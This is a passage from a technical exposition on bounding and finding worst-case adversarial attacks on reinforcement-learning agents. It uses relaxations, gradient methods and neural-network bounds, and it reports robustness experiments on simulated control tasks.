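A less convenient split takes longer. If the algorithm splits at 0.6, it can discard the upper range, which has a bound of 0.24, but the range from 0 to 0.6 has a bound of 0.30. Splitting that range at 0.3 gives bounds of 0.21 for the lower part and 0.27 for the upper part. Only the range from 0.3 to 0.6 then remains, and the worst damage lies between 0.25 and 0.27.

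The tester can also compute a cruder bound without a linear program, by letting tied probabilities differ as long as they all lie in the same short interval. The limits are then rectangular, so the tester can use the Bellman equation. In the chain variant, dividing the range of x into 10 equal intervals gives a bound of 0.30, and dividing it into 100 gives 0.255.

These methods work well when only a few probabilities are shared, but otherwise they can take exponential time, as the hardness results suggest. With ten intervals for each shared probability, there are 1,000 boxes for three probabilities and 10 billion for ten. Branch and bound may discard most of them early, but it is not guaranteed to. A tester can still stop the search at any time and have a valid upper bound and an actual attack.

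### Semidefinite relaxation

McCormick envelopes bound each product separately. A semidefinite relaxation also uses the fact that all the products come from the same unknowns. In the chain variant, the damage is x − x². Let X stand for x², and put the unknowns into the matrix

[ 1  x ]
[ x  X ]

If X equals x², this matrix is positive semidefinite, meaning that multiplying it by any vector on both sides never gives a negative number. For a matrix of this form, that is equivalent to X ≥ x². The relaxation keeps this condition and drops the requirement that X = x². The damage, x − X, is then at most x − x² and hence at most 1/4, which is the exact answer, obtained without any splitting.

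The semidefinite relaxation is not exact in general. In the colour example, it gives 3/4 and the McCormick bound is 1, while the worst damage is 2/3. Fixing the action for one colour makes even the McCormick bound exact in this example, so branch and bound finishes after one split into "push on red" and "hold on red".

| | True worst damage | Tie dropped | McCormick | Semidefinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
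| Chain variant | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two environments | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Three colours | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |

Goemans and Williamson proved in 1995 that the optimum of a maximum cut problem is at least about 87.8 per cent of its semidefinite bound. This guarantee covers attacks that reduce to maximum cut, as the colour example does, but it doesn't automatically extend to other attacks with tied choices.

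The tighter bound requires a matrix with an entry for every pair of unknowns. The shop's attack problem has 46,656 flows, so a direct semidefinite relaxation would need more than a billion distinct entries. A tester would have to restrict the matrix to small groups of unknowns, which weakens the bound.

Müller and Montúfar instead describe the feasible occupancy measures of a memoryless controller by explicit polynomial equations and inequalities, which makes the objective linear and puts all the non-convexity in the constraints. They used this formulation to solve a grid-world navigation problem with tools from polynomial optimisation.

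### Local solutions from sequential convex programming

Sequential convex programming looks for a good attack instead of a bound. It starts from a guess, replaces each product with its linear approximation near that guess, and solves the resulting convex program within a small region around the guess. The solution becomes the next guess. In the chain variant, the method starts at x = 0.2, moves by at most 0.1 at a time, and goes to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, where the damage reaches 1/4.

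With two possible environments, the result depends on the starting point. From x = y = 0.2, the method moves towards never pushing and stops there, with damage of 0.4. This attack is valid, so the worst damage is at least 0.4, but the output doesn't show that a better attack exists. Difference-of-convex methods, which write the objective as one convex function minus another, have the same limitation.

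Combining the method with a relaxation makes up for this by bounding the worst-case damage. The McCormick bound in this example is 0.6, so a tester who has found an attack with damage of 0.4 knows it may be as much as a third below the worst case. Restarting from x = y = 0.8 leads to always pushing, with damage of 0.6. This equals the bound, so the tester can stop searching.

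## Gradient methods on the non-convex problem

An adversary can also leave the problem in its original form and improve its attack policy by gradient ascent on the damage. This requires no table of transition probabilities, because the adversary can estimate the gradient from simulated runs. In the example with two environments, gradient ascent stopped at two-thirds of the maximum damage. Bhandari and Russo's theorem on stationary points implies that it cannot stop short of the maximum in the basic problem if runs start in every state that matters.

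### Gradient domination

A stronger property, gradient domination, limits how much more damage the adversary could do even when the gradient is small but not zero. Agarwal and colleagues prove it for ordinary agents, and it also holds for the adversary because the attack MDP is an ordinary Markov decision process.

Let J_μ(φ) be the expected discounted damage of attack φ when starting states follow μ. The adversary computes slopes with μ but may care about another starting distribution, ρ. Let d*(s) be the share of time that an optimal attack φ* spends in s when runs start from ρ, and define the distribution mismatch coefficient

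C = max_s d*(s)/μ(s).

The lemma is then

J_ρ(φ*) − J_ρ(φ) ≤ C/(1 − γ) × max_φ̄ ⟨φ̄ − φ, ∇J_μ(φ)⟩.

The last factor is the largest improvement that the gradient at φ predicts for a move from φ to any permitted policy φ̄. If it is zero and C is finite, φ is optimal.

The proof compares two policies through advantages. The advantage A(s,a,ā) is the extra damage from executing ā once and then following φ, compared with following φ from the start. Suppose the adversary switches from φ to φ* one time step at a time, beginning with the first. Each switch adds the average advantage of φ*'s choice in the states that φ* reaches at that step. Adding up all the switches gives the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002:

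J_ρ(φ*) − J_ρ(φ) = 1/(1 − γ) × Σ d*(s) π(a|s) φ*(ā|s,a) A(s,a,ā).

Let M(s,a) be the largest advantage of any admissible replacement at (s,a). It is never negative, because the advantages average to zero under φ itself. The gap is therefore at most

1/(1 − γ) × Σ d*(s) π(a|s) M(s,a).

By the slope formula given earlier, the largest first-order improvement is

1/(1 − γ) × Σ d(s) π(a|s) M(s,a),

where d(s) is the share of time that the *current* attack spends in s when runs start from μ. The two sums differ only in their weights, so the first is at most max_s d*(s)/d(s) times the second. The first step of each run alone contributes (1 − γ)μ(s) to d(s), which turns this ratio into C/(1 − γ).

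The victim's probabilities π(a|s) cancel in the ratio, so μ must cover the environment's states but needs no adjustment for actions the victim rarely intends. The proof also requires rectangular limits, because it takes the best replacement at each pair separately.

Agarwal and colleagues use the lemma to analyse projected gradient ascent, which takes a step along the slopes and then moves to the nearest valid policy. With N pairs, K replacements and one-step damage between 0 and 1, at least one of the first T attacks is within ε of the optimum if

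T > 64γNK C² / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²).

For the shop, with γ = 0.95 and ε = 1 out of a possible 20, this is about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ steps even if C is 1, its lowest possible value. Actual searches may need far fewer, but value iteration is guaranteed to need at most a few hundred sweeps. An adversary who has the full table of probabilities therefore has little reason to use gradient methods.

### Flat regions and wrong turns

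At the two-step chain's flat spot, x = y = 0, the optimal attack visits the second state and the current one never does, so max_s d*(s)/d(s) is infinite and the lemma gives no bound. The performance difference still gives the correct gap of 1, because a push in the second state has an advantage of 1 and the optimal attack gets there once. But the slopes multiply that advantage by the current attack's number of visits to the second state, which is zero.

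If half the runs start in the second state, the damage becomes (xy + y)/2, with slopes y/2 in x and (x + 1)/2 in y. At the origin these slopes are 0 and 1/2, so the search raises y first, then raises x as well once y is positive. With a step size of 0.1, it reaches x = y = 1 after 30 steps.

The lemma is exact at this starting point. For an undiscounted chain, expected visit counts replace d/(1 − γ). The optimal attack, starting from the first state, visits each state once, while the current attack under the new starting distribution visits each state 1/2 times on average. The ratio of these visit counts is 2 and the largest first-order improvement is 1/2, so their product equals the true gap of 1.

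Starting the search slightly away from the origin also works in the original chain, but only because the chain is short. From x = y = 0.01, a step size of 0.1 leads to the optimum in 49 steps. If a failure needed 20 successive pushes and the attack pushed with probability 1/4 in each state, every slope would be about 4 × 10⁻¹². An adversary that estimates slopes from runs would almost never see the failures it needs to learn from. Agarwal and colleagues prove that in a similar chain with four actions the higher derivatives are exponentially small too, so methods that use curvature to escape flat regions don't help.

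Poor coverage can also move the search away from the best attack. Suppose a hold in the first state does immediate damage of 0.1, so the total damage is xy + 0.1(1 − x). The slope in x is y − 0.1, which is negative while y is below 0.1. From x = 0.02 and y = 0, the search lowers x to 0 within three steps and stops there, with damage of 0.1 instead of the maximum of 1. If half the runs start in the second state, y passes 0.1 after two steps and x then rises.

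Unlike a tester with a simulator, an adversary that learns on a live system usually can't choose the state where each run starts, so its failure to find an effective attack is weak evidence that the victim is robust.

Another remedy is to change the step. The natural policy gradient rescales the slopes so that the frequency of visits drops out, and each update becomes

new φ(ā|s,a) ∝ φ(ā|s,a) exp(ηA(s,a,ā)/(1 − γ)),

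where η is the step size. A push in the second state of the chain then gains weight at the same rate however rarely runs get there. The adversary has to begin with positive probabilities everywhere, because multiplication leaves a zero at zero. Agarwal and colleagues show that 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates are enough, whatever the number of states or the value of C. For the shop with ε = 1, that is 800.

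However, each update needs the advantage of every state-action pair. Computing the advantages exactly requires the transition table, and estimating them requires data from the relevant states. When the result is extended to estimated advantages, the error again depends on how well the data cover the states an optimal policy visits.

### Hidden convexity through the occupancy measure

Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, reach the same conclusion by another route, which also covers aims that are not sums of rewards. They write the objective as F(Λ(φ)), where Λ maps a policy to its occupancy measure and F is concave. Hidden convexity here means that the policies and their occupancy measures form convex sets, that Λ is a one-to-one map between them, and that its inverse never changes abruptly. (The proof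 also requires the derivatives of Λ to change at a limited rate.)

Under these conditions, a non-optimal policy always has a direction of improvement. Because F is concave, its value a fraction α of the way along the straight line from the policy's occupancy measure ξ to an optimal measure ξ* is at least (1 − α)F(ξ) + αF(ξ*). The inverse map turns this line into a curve of policies. If the map is continuous with bounded slope, the policy changes at a finite rate as α increases from 0, and the objective rises in the curve's initial direction.

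The chain shows why the inverse map matters. On the line from "never push" to "always push", every point after the first corresponds to x = α and y = 1. The push probability in the second state therefore jumps from 0 to 1, and no small change of policy follows the line. When half the runs start in the second state, the same line gives x = α and y = 2α/(1 + α). This curve leaves the origin smoothly in the direction (1, 2). In that direction, the slopes (0, 1/2) give a predicted gain of 1, which is the whole gap.

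Zhang and colleagues prove that the conditions hold in finite problems if every state has a positive starting probability. Their bound on how fast the inverse map can change is inversely proportional to the smallest of these probabilities. Projected gradient ascent then has an error that shrinks like 1/k after k steps. For ordinary damage, the number of steps is at most about

40γNK C² / ((1 − γ)⁵ε),

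compared with 1/ε² in the earlier bound. The shop's figure drops from 1.8 × 10¹⁴ to 5.7 × 10¹², which is still far too many to be useful as a guarantee. If F curves downwards strongly enough in every direction, the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step.

Gradient methods are useful in practice mainly for objectives that have no Bellman equation. By the chain rule, the adversary can treat the gradient of F at the current occupancy measure as a reward for each combination of state, intended action and executed action, take an ordinary gradient step for that reward, and then recompute the reward. Estimating the whole measure takes too much data in a large problem, so Zhang and colleagues estimate the gradient by solving a separate max–min problem using sampled runs. The error is of order 1/√n for n runs.

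Damage minus a penalty on the average divergence also qualifies, because the divergence is convex in ξ. But the slope of the divergence becomes infinite when an attack makes a normally possible outcome impossible, for example by cancelling every order in the shop. A tester can avoid this by requiring the adversary to leave each action unchanged with at least some small probability.

### Gradient steps under a budget

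With a constraint, the search may get stuck at the edge of the permitted set as well as in a flat region. The method of Fatkhullin and colleagues also avoids bad stopping points in this case. It needs an invertible change of variables that makes both the objective and the constraint convex. After the change, the distance between any two policies must be at least a fixed positive multiple of their original distance. The method also needs a bounded set of policies, bounded slopes and a limit ρ on how sharply either function can curve downward.

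Write B(φ) for the amount by which attack φ exceeds its average budget. From the current attack φ_k, each round approximately solves

maximise J(φ) − ρ‖φ − φ_k‖² subject to B(φ) + ρ‖φ − φ_k‖² ≤ τ,

where τ is a small permitted violation. The squared distance is strong enough to make this a convex program. It also rewards small moves, but it can't trap the search, because a step of size α along the curve towards the optimum gains an amount proportional to α and costs only an amount proportional to α². The allowance τ leaves room for that cost in the constraint.

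When half the chain's runs start in the second state and the average budget is one push, ρ = 1/2 and the first round from x = y = 0 maximises (xy + y)/2 − (x² + y²)/2. The solution, x = 1/3 and y = 2/3, satisfies the round's constraint. Later rounds approach x = 1/2 and y = 1, the optimal attack found earlier by linear programming. If every run starts in the first state, ρ = 1 and the first round maximises xy − x² − y², which is never positive, so the method stays at the origin.

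When the functions are smooth, as the damage and the average budget are in a finite problem, the method needs on the order of 1/ε² gradient evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors. This improves to 1/ε if some policy strictly satisfies the constraint, which is always true for a budgeted adversary because it can interfere very rarely. For non-smooth functions, the order is 1/ε³. A second method replaces the functions with shifted linear approximations. It reaches 1/ε in the smooth case without requiring a strictly feasible policy, if the adversary knows the optimal value or the problem satisfies strong duality.

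These guarantees apply to the final attack. Fatkhullin and colleagues point out that earlier work on such problems bounded only the average violation over all rounds, so an attack well under budget could offset one well over it.

Budgets make coverage harder to arrange because changing the starting distribution also changes which attack is optimal. With a budget of half a push and half the runs starting in the second state, the best attack uses the whole budget there, so x = 0 and y = 1. From the first state, that attack does no damage, although damage of 1/4 is possible. If only a tenth of the runs start in the second state, the search finds x ≈ 0.22 and y = 1, which does damage of 0.22. A tester can instead keep the original starting distribution and require every replacement to have at least a small probability. The second state then always receives some visits, and this minimum is a linear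 constraint in both the policy and the occupancy measure. In long chains, however, those visits become exponentially rare.

### Which constraints qualify

Most of the constraints that fit into a convex program over occupancy measures also meet these conditions, as long as runs cover the states.

| Constraint | Form in the occupancy measure | Does the guarantee apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each replacement | linear | yes |
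| Average budget, same discount factor as the damage | linear | yes |
| Hard budget | linear once the state includes the remaining budget | yes, if runs cover the remaining budgets too |
| Average divergence | convex | yes, if the slopes stay finite |
| Same probabilities in two states | bilinear | no |
| Different discount factors for damage and budget | needs two measures | no |
| Deterministic attack | separate points | no |

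A tie between two states shows why a single change of variables must work for both the constraints and the objective. The tie is linear in the policy and the damage is linear in the occupancy measure, but in general no one change of variables makes both convex. In the chain variant where the adversary must hold first and push second, the tied damage x(1 − x) is concave, but with many colours the same kind of tie leads to the maximum-cut problem.

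Fatkhullin and colleagues prove that constrained optimisation is NP-hard in general when the objective and the constraint become convex under different changes of variables. Their proof encodes integer programming by linking each unknown y to a second unknown z through the constraint z = cos(2πy). The objective penalises any departure of z from 1, which pulls y towards whole numbers. The penalty needs a large weight, which the printed objective leaves out. The objective is already convex, and the constraint becomes convex if z − cos(2πy) replaces z. Each function therefore satisfies a form of gradient domination on its own, yet the combined problem is as hard as integer programming. A tester who has checked only that the damage has no bad stationary points can't conclude that a constrained search will succeed.

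### Policy updates as differences of convex functions

Many learning methods avoid the products of probabilities by optimising a simpler function at each update. They average the new policy's advantages over the states that the old policy visits, which ignores how earlier changes affect later states. In *Convex-Concave Reinforcement Learning*, Deshmukh, Chittepu and colleagues (2026) keep the products but rewrite them in a more convenient form. Their work concerns ordinary agents, but the derivation applies unchanged to an attack.

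Suppose the current attack is φ_n, and let

ℓ(s,a,ā) = ln[φ(ā|s,a)/φ_n(ā|s,a)].

The adversary can evaluate a new attack φ on runs generated by φ_n if it weights each run by how much more likely φ makes it. The victim's and the environment's probabilities are the same under both attacks, so they cancel, and only the adversary's own choices remain in the weight. The exact improvement in damage is

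J(φ) − J(φ_n) = E[ Σ_t γᵗ exp(ℓ₀ + … + ℓ_t) A_t ],

where the expectation is over runs of φ_n, ℓ_t is the log-ratio of the replacement chosen at step t, and A_t is its advantage under φ_n. The exponential of a sum is convex. Terms with positive advantages therefore add up to a convex function J⁺, and those with negative advantages to minus another convex function, J⁻. The improvement is J⁺ − J⁻.

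In the chain with x = y = 1/2, let p and q be the log-ratios for pushing in the first and second states, and p′ and q′ those for holding. The advantages are ±1/4 in the first state and ±1/2 in the second, which gives

J⁺ = (eᵖ + e^(p+q))/8 and J⁻ = (e^(p′) + e^(p+q′))/8.

Their difference equals xy − 1/4, the true change in damage.

To maximise J⁺ − J⁻, the method replaces J⁺ with its tangent at the current point ℓ_r and solves

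minimise J⁻(ℓ) − ∇J⁺(ℓ_r)·ℓ + (κ/2)‖ℓ − ℓ_r‖²

within a trust region, a limit on how far the new policy may depart from φ_n. The constant κ controls the size of each move. This program is convex, and since a convex function never lies below its tangent, it doesn't overestimate the gain.

The probabilities at each pair must still sum to 1, which is a nonlinear constraint on ℓ. Splitting this constraint into a convex inequality and a linearised one, as is standard, would prevent the policy from ever changing, because only the current point satisfies both. Deshmukh and colleagues instead require each step to keep the sum at 1 to first order, then rescale the probabilities. The rescaling changes ℓ only on the order of the squared step length, so a large enough κ preserves the improvement. A lower limit on each probability keeps the logarithms finite.

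For finite problems, they prove that when each subproblem is solved exactly, the objective improves in every round and the smallest squared step in R rounds is at most a constant divided by R. Under a technical condition on the active constraints, any point that the iterates approach is stationary, but they don't claim that it is globally optimal within the trust region. A separate theorem shows that successive policy updates approach the neighbourhood of an overall optimum, but it assumes that each inner solution is already close to globally optimal.

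Gradient domination can fill part of this gap. If the weights cover the whole run, the objective is the exact damage. The trust region and the probability limits in the theorem apply to each state separately, so the earlier proof still works if we replace the best replacement with the best *permitted* mixture of replacements. All replacements have positive probability, so the attack visits every state that any attack can reach. A stationary point is then the best attack within the trust region. The argument fails if the method shortens the products to a window of k steps, where k is more than one but less than the length of the run, because the objective is then no longer the damage.

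The experiments use such windows because the variance of the weights grows quickly with the window's length. They also rescale the probabilities only after the last round and fit a neural network to the result, so the guarantees do not apply to them. In a small test problem where the best first action brings an immediate loss, much like the chain in which holding does damage of 0.1, a two-step window took 1.4 updates on average to reach 90 per cent of the optimal return, while PPO, a widely used method that optimises a single-step objective, took 3.3.

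In longer versions with four to six successive decisions, the method of Deshmukh and colleagues needed 1.2 to 1.3 updates when its window covered all the decisions, while PPO's average rose from 3.9 to 9.4. They attribute the widening gap to treating several decisions at once, but their results only partly support that. With a one-step window, their method needed 1.3 updates for four decisions and 1.6 for six, so most of its lead over PPO at those lengths must come from something else. For five decisions, it needed 5.7 updates with a one-step window and 9.2 with a two-step window, both more than PPO's 5.4.

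Longer windows did not consistently help on four standard control tasks, and they clearly hurt performance on two of them. On a simulated sepsis treatment with 20 decisions, the two-step method and PPO both ended with about 82 per cent of patients surviving, close to the optimum of 84. Survival averaged over training was 81.5 per cent for the two-step method and 73.2 for PPO. That result depended on a tight limit on the log-ratios. With a loose limit and a window of three steps, final survival was only 11 per cent.

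## Continuous actions and neural networks

A robot's motors accept any torque within a range, so an adversary that tampers with them can choose from infinitely many replacement actions. Tables and linear programs then need an approximation. The simplest is a grid, but its size grows quickly with the number of dimensions. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner and common benchmark, has six motors, so ten levels for each give a million possible actions. Its state has 17 numbers, so ten levels for each give 10¹⁷ states.

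The problem remains convex, because an occupancy measure can also be a distribution over a continuous space, and the damage and the flow constraints are still linear in it. But the linear program now has infinitely many unknowns and constraints. A tester can shrink the dual program by restricting D to functions of a simple form, such as quadratics. Any such D that satisfies the dual inequalities still bounds the damage, provided that it does not grow too fast along a run. However, the tester still has to find a way to check the inequality for every combination of state, intended action and replacement.

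### The Bellman step over a bounded perturbation

The adversary of Nie and colleagues adds a perturbation δ to the action, with no component larger than ε. If the victim never randomises and intends π(s) in state s, its worst-case value satisfies

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[ min_δ Q(s′, π(s′) + δ) ].

Nie and colleagues prove that repeated updates of this kind converge to the true worst case from any initial guess, as they do in a finite problem. The proof assumes an exact minimum over δ at each update, but this minimisation is itself non-convex when Q is a neural network.

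A network with a single input is enough to cause trouble. Most networks consist largely of ReLUs (rectified linear units), which output max(0, z) for an input z. Suppose two of them estimate the damage of a perturbation δ between −1 and 1 as

D(δ) = max(0, δ) − 2 max(0, δ − ½).

The estimate is 0 for negative δ, rises to ½ at δ = ½ and falls back to 0 at δ = 1. Nie and colleagues search for the best δ by projected gradient descent. Here, the gradient is zero at every negative δ, so a search that starts there never moves and the damage stays at 0. Half of all random starts fail this way.

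With one input, a few restarts are enough, since ten random starts all fail only once in 1,024 attempts. If an attack on six motors had a slope to follow only when all six components were positive, one random start in 64 would succeed, and ten starts would all fail about 85 per cent of the time. No known method avoids such difficulties in general, and Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that checking properties of this kind for ReLU networks is NP-complete.

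When a search misses the minimum, the victim looks safer than it is, and these errors add up over time. If every search returns a value at most g above the true minimum, the computed worst-case value can be too high by as much as γg/(1 − γ), which is 9.9 for γ = 0.99 and g = 0.1.

### Linear Markov decision processes

Some continuous problems have enough structure to avoid networks altogether. In a linear Markov decision process, the transition probabilities have the form

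P(s′|s,a) = f(s,a)·m(s′),

where f and m are vectors with d entries and f is known. The theorem of McMahan and colleagues that their meta-MDP is then linear as well requires the observations, the rewards and the victim policy to have this form too. It allows one entry more than the longer of the environment's and the victim's vectors, to hold the adversary's reward.

However, that is too few entries. In the shop, if the adversary leaves the stock alone at the first of the four sub-steps, "5 items" becomes "5 items and an observation", never "6 items and an observation". The vectors in the proof depend on the next state only through its observation, so they give both outcomes the same probability. No other vectors with d entries can fix this when there are more than d states, because with n states the first sub-step produces n distributions that do not overlap, and vectors with d entries can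 produce at most d linearly independent distributions.

For attacks on actions alone, this does not matter, because the simpler attack MDP on pairs (s,a) is linear anyway. Its transition probabilities are f(s,ā)·[π(a′|s′)m(s′)], which have the required form for *any* victim policy, including a neural network. The value of a replacement ā is then

c(s,a,ā) + γ f(s,ā)·w,

where w is a list of d numbers that summarises all future damage. However many states there are, the adversary has to find only these d numbers.

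Suppose a robot's next state always comes from one of two fixed distributions, "upright" or "fallen", and the replacement ā determines the probability p(s,ā) that it comes from "fallen". Then w has two entries, the expected future damage after a draw from each distribution. If these are 4 and 10, and all replacements do the same immediate damage, the adversary should pick the ā with the largest p. This is easy if there are only a few replacements. If ā is continuous and p has several peaks, finding the highest one is again a non-concave problem. Linearity in this sense removes the dependence on the number of states but does not make the choice of action easy.

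Few physical systems fit the model with a small d. If the next state is a deterministic function of the current state and action, d must be at least the number of possible next states. Systems with linear dynamics are therefore usually not low-dimensional linear Markov decision processes, despite the name, and they need a separate method.

### Linear dynamics with Gaussian noise

Let x be the difference between a room's temperature and its target, and suppose that

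x′ = Lx + y + w.

The number L combines the building's behaviour with the controller's correction, y is the effect of the adversary's interference, and w is normally distributed noise with variance 1. With L = 0.5 and no attack, the controller halves the deviation at every step, apart from the noise.

Russo and Proutiere study an adversary that gains β for each unit of squared deviation and pays for the relative entropy between attacked and normal behaviour. Shifting a normal distribution with variance 1 by y has a relative entropy of y²/2. Over a single step, an adversary that uses a fixed push therefore maximises

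β E[x′²] − y²/2 = β(Lx + y)² + β − y²/2.

The coefficient of y² is β − ½, so the problem is a convex program only while β stays below ½. Setting the slope to zero then gives

y = βLx/(½ − β).

With L = 0.5 and x = 2, the best push is 0.25 at β = 0.1, 4 at β = 0.4 and 49 at β = 0.49. When β is above ½, each increase in the push adds more damage than relative-entropy penalty, so the adversary's gain has no upper limit.

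A size limit on y keeps the optimum finite for every β. For β above ½, the best push is then as large as the limit allows, in the direction of Lx. With many motors, the difficulty of the problem depends on the type of limit. If each motor has its own limit, maximising a convex quadratic function is NP-hard, because it includes the maximum-cut problem as a special case. If the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, hidden convexity makes the problem solvable in polynomial time.

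Over several steps, the threshold for β is lower, because a deviation that the adversary causes now persists into later steps. Suppose the most the adversary can still gain from deviation x is βPx² plus a constant. At the end of the run P is 1, and working backwards gives

P_t = 1 + L²P_{t+1}/(1 − 2βP_{t+1}),

as long as βP_{t+1} is below ½. With L = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the successive values of P are 1, 1.42, 1.82 and 2.66. Since 0.2 × 2.66 exceeds ½, an adversary with four pushes can already gain without limit, even though its single-step problem has a finite solution.

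The recursion converges over a long run only if β is at most (1 − |L|)²/2, which is 0.125 for L = 0.5. At that value of β, the attacked system multiplies each deviation by 1 instead of 0.5, so deviations no longer die out. Russo and Proutiere prove that multidimensional systems also have a threshold β\*, below which an optimal attack exists for every run length. In their two-dimensional example, β\* is about 0.373, and the controller shrinks even the slowest-fading deviation to about 13 per cent of its size at each step. The one-dimensional formula gives a similar threshold, 0.375, for L = 0.134.

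### Why random pushes do better

Adding randomness of variance R to the push raises the mean squared deviation by R. For small R, the relative entropy rises by only about R²/4, so adding some randomness always improves the attack. Russo and Proutiere derive the best normally distributed push and prove that it beats every deterministic one. They say that searching over all distributions is hard because the first-order condition is an integral equation with no simple solution.

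In one dimension, though, the normally distributed push is optimal among all distributions. For any payoff F(x′) and normal distribution of outcomes q, the distribution p that maximises the expected payoff minus KL(p, q) is proportional to q·e^F, if that product has a finite integral. Here F is βx′² and q has mean Lx and variance 1, so p is also normal, with mean Lx/(1 − 2β) and variance 1/(1 − 2β). This variance is larger than 1, so the adversary can produce p by adding a normally distributed push to the existing noise. Over several steps, the same argument applies at each step with βP in place of β.

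### Bounding a network with a convex relaxation

Neural networks have no such formulas, but a tester can still compute an upper bound on the damage a network predicts. The method replaces each ReLU with linear inequalities, much as McCormick envelopes replace products. Let z stand for max(0, δ), with δ between −1 and 1. The graph of this function is a bent line, which is not a convex set. The smallest convex set that contains it is the triangle

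z ≥ 0, z ≥ δ, z ≤ (δ + 1)/2.

At δ = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows anything up to ½.

In the two-unit example, the estimated damage is z − 2v, where v = max(0, δ − ½). An upper bound on the damage needs only lower bounds on v, which are v ≥ 0 and v ≥ δ − ½. The relaxed problem is then a linear program with an optimum of ¾ at δ = ½, compared with a true maximum of ½. A cruder method that uses only the range of each unit, with z ≤ 1 and v ≥ 0, gives a bound of 1.

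Splitting the range at δ = 0 removes the gap. For negative δ, the first unit is off, so z = 0 and the damage is 0. For positive δ, it is on, so z = δ and the linear program returns ½, the exact answer. In a large network, each unit that could be either on or off may require such a split, and n of them can produce 2ⁿ cases. Small perturbations keep the number of cases down because many units stay on or stay off throughout the range. Larger perturbations leave more units undecided, and the slack in one layer widens the ranges in the next.

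### From one step to a whole run

A bound on the effect of a single perturbation also limits the damage of a long attack. Let Q(s,a) be the victim's true expected return after taking action a in state s, without later perturbations, and suppose no admissible perturbation lowers Q by more than b in any state. By the performance difference lemma, the total loss is the discounted sum of these one-step losses along the attacked run, so it is at most b/(1 − γ). With b = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 50.

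These values were a poor guide for a greedy adversary in the two-step chain, where the first push has no effect on Q. They still give a correct bound there, because the second push lowers Q by 1 and the two losses sum to the true damage of 1.

In practice, the tester has a learned network instead of the true Q. A network that outputs the same number for every state and action passes the test with b = 0, however vulnerable the victim is. If the network is known to be within e of the true values everywhere, the bound becomes (b + 2e)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, an e of 0.1 adds 20 to the bound. But e is usually unknown, and a small error on the victim's ordinary runs does not bound it, because an attack may drive the victim into states that those runs never reached.

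To obtain a guarantee, the tester has to check the network against the environment. One way is to train a network for D and then verify the inequalities of the dual program. This requires a reliable model of the environment and a proof that covers the whole state space, since checking only sampled states can miss violations elsewhere.

### Attackers that learn

Most researchers instead train an attacker and measure how much damage it does. An influential early design is PA-AD, the attack on observations from *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* Earlier learned attackers chose the false observation directly, which is difficult when observations are images. In PA-AD, a "director" learns which way to push the victim's action probabilities, and an "actor" computes a false observation that pushes them as far as possible in that direction. In an Atari game, the director works with at most 18 actions instead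 of thousands of pixels.

The paper proves that some optimal attack always pushes the victim's policy to the edge of what the permitted observations can achieve, so a director that chooses only a direction can still be optimal. This guarantee applies to the training objective, but the director may still fail to learn the best directions. An adversary that changes the actions of a six-motor robot has less need for this division of work, because its choice consists of only six numbers.

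Nie and colleagues studied attacks on actions in seven simulated control tasks. They compared ordinary training, training under random noise, the adversarial training of Tessler and colleagues, and their own method, which also trains the policy to do well against the worst perturbation. They attacked each resulting policy in several ways. The weakest attack adds random perturbations. A greedy attack picks the δ that most reduces the victim's ordinary Q-value. The strongest uses a network trained with the worst-case Bellman equation, so it takes later attacks into account. The table gives average returns for policies based on TD3, a standard method for training deterministic policies.

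| Task | Training | No attack | Random | Greedy | Worst-case network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | ordinary | 5,548 | 5,447 | 3,435 | 719 |
| | with random noise | 5,330 | 4,766 | 3,283 | 2,130 |
| | Nie and colleagues | 6,228 | 5,793 | 4,928 | 2,853 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | ordinary | 3,953 | 3,925 | 1,938 | 740 |
| | Tessler and colleagues | 2,616 | 2,571 | 2,389 | 1,070 |
| | Nie and colleagues | 4,725 | 4,713 | 4,006 | 1,172 |
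| HalfCheetah | ordinary | 9,745 | 8,985 | 5,984 | 2,941 |
| | Nie and colleagues | 12,088 | 11,036 | 7,786 | 3,228 |

On Walker2d, random perturbations reduced the ordinary policy's return by less than 1 per cent, while the strongest attack reduced it by 81 per cent. Testing only against weak attacks can also lead to the wrong ranking of policies. On Ant, the ordinary policy did better than the noise-trained one under both the random and the greedy attack, but under the strongest attack it kept only a third as much return as the noise-trained policy.

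The policies trained by Nie and colleagues had the highest average in every column, and on Ant the improvement was large. Elsewhere, the evidence for robustness to the strongest attack is weaker. On Walker2d, their lead over the method of Tessler and colleagues was 102 points, smaller than either standard error (317 and 229). On HalfCheetah, the strongest attack reduced their policy's return by 73 per cent and the ordinary policy's by 70 per cent, so their policy's higher return under attack may owe more to better general performance than to resistance.

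The strongest attack is also only the strongest that Nie and colleagues tried. It relies on a learned network and an approximate search for δ, and both can miss a better attack. The true worst case for any of these policies may therefore be lower than the value in the last column.

If an attack used for training is too strong, the victim may have no way to succeed and so nothing to learn from. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, January 2026) adjusts the attack's strength so that a victim adapted to the attack could still recover a fraction α of the gap between its worst-case and normal returns. For example, if these returns are 20 and 100 and α is 0.6, a return of at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68 must remain possible.

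They point out that the attacks permitted by this rule generally do not form a convex set. In the two-step chain, for example, suppose the victim can only hold and α = 0.8, so an attack from the first state may do at most 0.2 damage. Pushing only in the first state or only in the second does no damage, but the average of these two attacks does 0.25, which exceeds the limit.

In practice, a network estimates the victim's return at each attack strength, and the attacker concentrates on the strengths allowed under that estimate. Schott and colleagues first tried this on a fixed HalfCheetah policy. As intended, lowering α made the attacks stronger and the returns lower. They then trained the policy against such attacks for another 30 million steps and compared it with policies trained against attacks of constant or random strength.

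Policies trained against attacks of one strength performed well only against attacks of about that strength. Training with random strengths protected against a wider range of attacks, and the adaptive method with α = 0.6 did better still, both with and without an attack. These results come from three training runs per setting. All the attacks falsified observations, so whether the method also protects against changed actions is an open question.

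### What a failed attack shows

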